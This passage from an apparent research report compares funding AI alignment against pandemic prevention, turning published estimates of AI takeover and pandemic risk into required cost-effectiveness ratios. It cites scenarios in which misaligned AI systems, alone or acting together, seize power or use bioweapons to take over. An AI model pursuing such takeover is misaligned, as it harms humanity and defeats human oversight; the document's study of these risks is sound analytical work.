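The biosecurity researcher Will Bradshaw objected to both halves of the argument. He argued that the limits evolution places on pathogens aren't physical limits, and that people will probably get much better at finding dangerous designs over the next hundred years. He also pointed out that states, most notably the Soviet Union, put enormous effort into biological weapons that they intended to spread widely. If the funder accepts the first point and raises Fodor's 1% to 50%, leaving his other guesses alone, q becomes 1 in 10,000. The required ratio then falls from 250 to 5, which is low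 enough that pandemic work could be the better choice.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the AI half. He thought an AI misaligned enough to subjugate people was very unlikely to change its mind later, so he replaced Fodor's last 10% with 99%. He also thought that many AI systems acting together were a more likely threat than a single one. His version multiplies an 80% chance of general AI, a 10% chance that many systems want to take power and together succeed, and the 99%, giving about 8%. If the funder accepts both replies, the required ratio rises to about 870, because Shah's correction to p is larger than Bradshaw's correction to q.

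The four "survival stories" in Cappelen and colleagues' paper offer another way to test Fodor's 0.05%. In the first, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. In the others, humanity bans such systems, the systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four protections to fail. For the risk to be 0.05%, each would need about an 85% chance of working, given that the ones before it had failed. Cappelen and colleagues think that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence. But their time frame is much longer than Fodor's, and scientific barriers are far more likely to last 100 years than 3,000.

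### Cotra's advice to move to biosecurity

On 2 October 2025, Ajeya Cotra advised that some generalists should move to biosecurity. Her estimates are 20–30% for AI and 1–3% for biology. The required ratio is 8 with 20% for AI and 3% for biology, 42 with 30% and 1%, and about 16 at the midpoints of 25% and 2%. The midpoint ratio is above the range of 1 to 10, so her advice needs either an unusually high R or some other adjustment.

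Apart from neglectedness, her main reason is that biosecurity has plenty of straightforward work that could solve a large part of the problem. Such work is harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. She thinks the move should appeal most to people with a background in engineering or the hard sciences, those who doubt that their AI work is helping, and those who prefer technical problems with clear feedback to communications and politics. She adds that biology isn't her field and that she relies partly on others' judgment of how large the risk is.

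The next day, the forecaster Eli Lifland asked whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes involving AI, and whether it allowed for superintelligence arriving soon. Cotra replied on 6 October that she was largely deferring to a colleague who posts as ASB, and that his numbers took short timelines into account. She guessed that they included people using AI to make worse bioweapons, but not misaligned AIs using bioweapons to take over. This report divides such cases between p and q in the same way. She acknowledged that her comparison somewhat favoured AI, because pandemic defences could also help against such takeovers, but she didn't think the skew was giant.

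The AI risk that runs through pathogens may be larger than she suggests. If a tenth of a 25% AI risk runs through pathogens, that is 2.5 percentage points, which is more than her whole estimate for biology. If the pandemic grant removes the same fraction of this risk as of other pandemic risk, the required ratio falls from 16 to about 6. If the share is a twentieth, the ratio falls to 9. Either adjustment brings her advice within the defensible range. With a share of a tenth, Ord's ratio falls only from 3.2 to 2.4, because he rates pandemic risk higher relative to AI risk than she does.

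Lifland also objected that comparing chances of catastrophe ignores the value of making a future with AI go especially well. Cotra agreed that this could be a strong reason for some people to stay in AI. But she thought most of the generalists she had in mind were working on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, where the comparison with biology was fair.

David Thorstad raised a third objection. He sees little evidence for existential risk from biology and said he had struggled to get anyone to describe a plausible case. ASB answered with mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk if people were unprepared. If Thorstad's doubts justified cutting q to 0.1%, the required ratio at a p of 25% would be over 300, too large for Cotra's argument about neglectedness to offset.

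Her advice is also about where people should work. The count of full-time staff suggested an R of 7 for the two fields. An engineer whose usefulness in biosecurity relative to AI safety is a little more than twice the average worker's would have a personal R of 16. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* gives similar advice to the next three to five people who can run a large project on their own and don't mind which field they join. According to the post, biosecurity has a clear plan and available funding but lacks people to carry out the plan. This strengthens the case for moving people into biosecurity, but weakens the case for sending another million dollars unless the money is used to recruit them.

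### Surveys that cover both risks

Few sources give both p and q. The table below adds two surveys to the individual estimates. The first was taken at the 2008 conference in Oxford, where, according to Aird's database, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI and 2% from an engineered pandemic. The second is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, for which the table uses the superforecasters' medians.

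| Source | p | q | Required ratio, fixed fractions | S-shaped curve | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 (extinction) | 5% | 2% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (extinction) | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (a tenth of people die) | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
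| Cotra, 2025 (most favourable to pandemic work) | 20% | 3% | 8.1 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Cotra, 2025 (midpoints) | 25% | 2% | 16 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Cotra, 2025 (most favourable to alignment) | 30% | 1% | 42 | 30 | 21 |

Ord's estimates and those from the Oxford conference are close enough to the break-even that a small change in R reverses the choice. Fodor's estimates and the superforecasters' extinction figures would reach break-even only at an R that neither the spending figures nor the project examples support, unless the funder also credits pandemic defences with stopping some AI takeovers. The curve hardly matters in any of these cases, because it makes a large difference only when p is high.

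Individual answers varied very widely around the tournament's medians. A commenter on a later survey calculated that the middle 90% of answers on extinction through AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, after leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero. The experts were also more worried about extinction in general than the superforecasters were. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the total risk of extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

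The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. This gives the funder no reason to prefer either group's forecasts, although accuracy over three years is weak evidence of how well either group can forecast a catastrophe that might happen in 2080.

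The Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about AI between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The estimate is 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant.

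The panel didn't estimate pandemic risk separately, but its answers limit how large q could be. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk from all causes at 15%. If the AI risk is 10% and independent of the rest, the risk from all other causes is about 5.6%. If pandemics made up all of that, the required ratio would be 1.9. If they made up a third, roughly their share of the non-AI risk in the superforecasters' 2022 answers, the ratio would be about 6.

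With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. The other risks then total about 4.8%. The required ratio is 0.4 if they are all pandemics and 1.3 if a third of them are. These calculations are rough because the median answers to different questions may not be consistent with each other. Some panellists also thought AI was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so their AI figure may include the risk of pandemics that people would cause with AI's help.

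### Estimates of AI risk alone

Most sources give a p but no q, so each cell in the next table has two numbers. The first pairs p with Ord's q of 1 in 30, and the second pairs it with 1 in 100, which is the bottom of Cotra's range and roughly a third of Ord's estimate, in case his is three times too high.

| Source of p | p | Required ratio, fixed fractions | S-shaped curve | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
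| Machine-learning researchers, 2017 | 5% | 1.5 / 5.2 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 1.4 / 4.8 |
| Shah's reply to Fodor | 8% | 2.5 / 8.6 | 2.4 / 8.0 | 2.2 / 7.4 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 (median) | 25% | 9.7 / 33 | 7.5 / 25 | 5.6 / 19 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 (highest) | 95% | 551 / 1,881 | 28.5 / 95 | 1.4 / 4.8 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | 290,000 / 990,000 | 30 / 100 | 0.003 / 0.01 |

The first row comes from a survey of people who publish in machine learning, which Aird includes in his database. They gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad (for example, extinction). The question had no end date, so 5% may be too high for one century. With either value of q, the required ratio falls within the range of 1 to 10, so these researchers' views don't settle the choice.

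*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives answers from February 2026 by 59 AI safety leaders who attended a meeting on existential risk. They estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. If AI and a pandemic risk of 1 in 30 were the only causes, a total of 25% would mean a p of 22.4% and a required ratio of 8.4, instead of the 9.7 required if AI accounts for the whole 25%. The mean answer was 34%, which gives a ratio of 15 if all of it is AI. If the funder gives every respondent equal weight, she should use the mean.

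She has good reasons not to rely too heavily on the survey. People who think AI is harmless rarely become AI safety leaders, and one commenter thought the invitations covered only about 30% of the thinking in the field. Some respondents also didn't regard permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe if human values survived. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility.

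Despite their high p, these leaders leaned slightly towards spending less on misalignment. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), their average answer for work on misaligned AI takeover was −0.14. They preferred work against people using AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78. Only 15% chose technical safety research among the fields that most needed significantly more resources. One respondent thought national security agencies would probably handle AI-enabled bioterrorism, while another saw biosecurity as one of the ways to avoid an AI takeover. A funder who shares their p might therefore still want to compare pandemic prevention with an AI policy grant before choosing alignment research.

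Another commenter, Buck, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and mostly agrees with an estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction a quarter of the time. Paired with Ord's q, the 35% gives a required ratio of at least 16, because a takeover must be at least as likely over a whole century as over ten years. Ord's q covers more than extinction, so the funder would be comparing different outcomes by pairing it with only the chance of extinction, about 9%. That would give a ratio of 2.8 and make the two causes look roughly equal.

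For the very high estimates, the curve matters more than q. A p of 95% favours alignment overwhelmingly with fixed fractions and strongly on the S-shaped curve. On the steeper curve it gives the same ratio as a p of 5%, which favours pandemic prevention with a K of 3 and Ord's q. Yampolskiy's 99.99% favours alignment overwhelmingly with fixed fractions and pandemic prevention overwhelmingly on the steeper curve. For someone with a p like his, whether companies would use good safety research affects the choice far more than any plausible revision of q.

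### Whether doubts about AI favour pandemic work

The sceptics' own figures often favour AI safety despite their low p, because their q is even lower. The superforecasters put extinction through AI at only 0.38%. With their own q of 0.01%, the required ratio is 38. With Ord's q, it would be 0.11, which would clearly favour pandemic prevention. Fodor's p gives a ratio of 250 with his own q and about 0.014 with Ord's. To combine a sceptic's p with Ord's q, the funder needs a reason to trust the sceptic only on AI and Ord only on pandemics.

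The two estimates tend to fall together because neither kind of catastrophe has ever happened, and anyone who wants historical evidence before believing in an existential risk will lower both. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* argues that Ord doesn't provide enough support for his 1 in 30. Its author had already criticised Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much lower estimates for lacking credible support. One of these, for biological warfare and terrorism, comes to about 0.02% a century if the annual risk stays constant. With an R of 3, the break-even is then about 0.06%, and even the superforecasters' p is above it.

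Doubts about AI in particular mainly lower the estimate of AI risk. When the experts in the 2026 survey imagined slow rather than rapid AI progress, their estimate of AI risk fell from 10% to 2%, but the implied risk from everything else fell only from about 5.6% to 4.8%. Someone who expects AI to remain an assistant for decades but takes mirror bacteria seriously can reasonably combine a p of 1% with a q of 1 in 30. Her required ratio is 0.3, so she should fund pandemic prevention.

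*Longtermists should work on AI* presents the opposite combination. It expects powerful AI within a few decades and names nanotechnology as probably the second-largest risk, so pandemics rank third at best. Someone with that view needs a very high R to choose pandemic prevention, although the post makes an exception for people whose skills don't suit AI work.

Low estimates can also favour pandemic prevention through the smaller disasters that this measure leaves out. The superforecasters thought pathogens had a 1.8% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, counting natural and engineered ones together, but almost no chance of causing extinction. Suppose the funder counts expected deaths instead of the chance of losing humanity's future, and assumes that each catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of the world's population. The expected share of people killed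 is then

AI: 0.38% + (2.13% − 0.38%) / 10 = 0.56%

pathogens: 0.012% + (1.8% − 0.012%) / 10 = 0.19%

If each grant removes the same fraction of smaller catastrophes as of larger ones, the required ratio is about 2.9, compared with 38 for extinction alone. At an R of 3, a funder who accepts the superforecasters' numbers would find the two grants almost equal.
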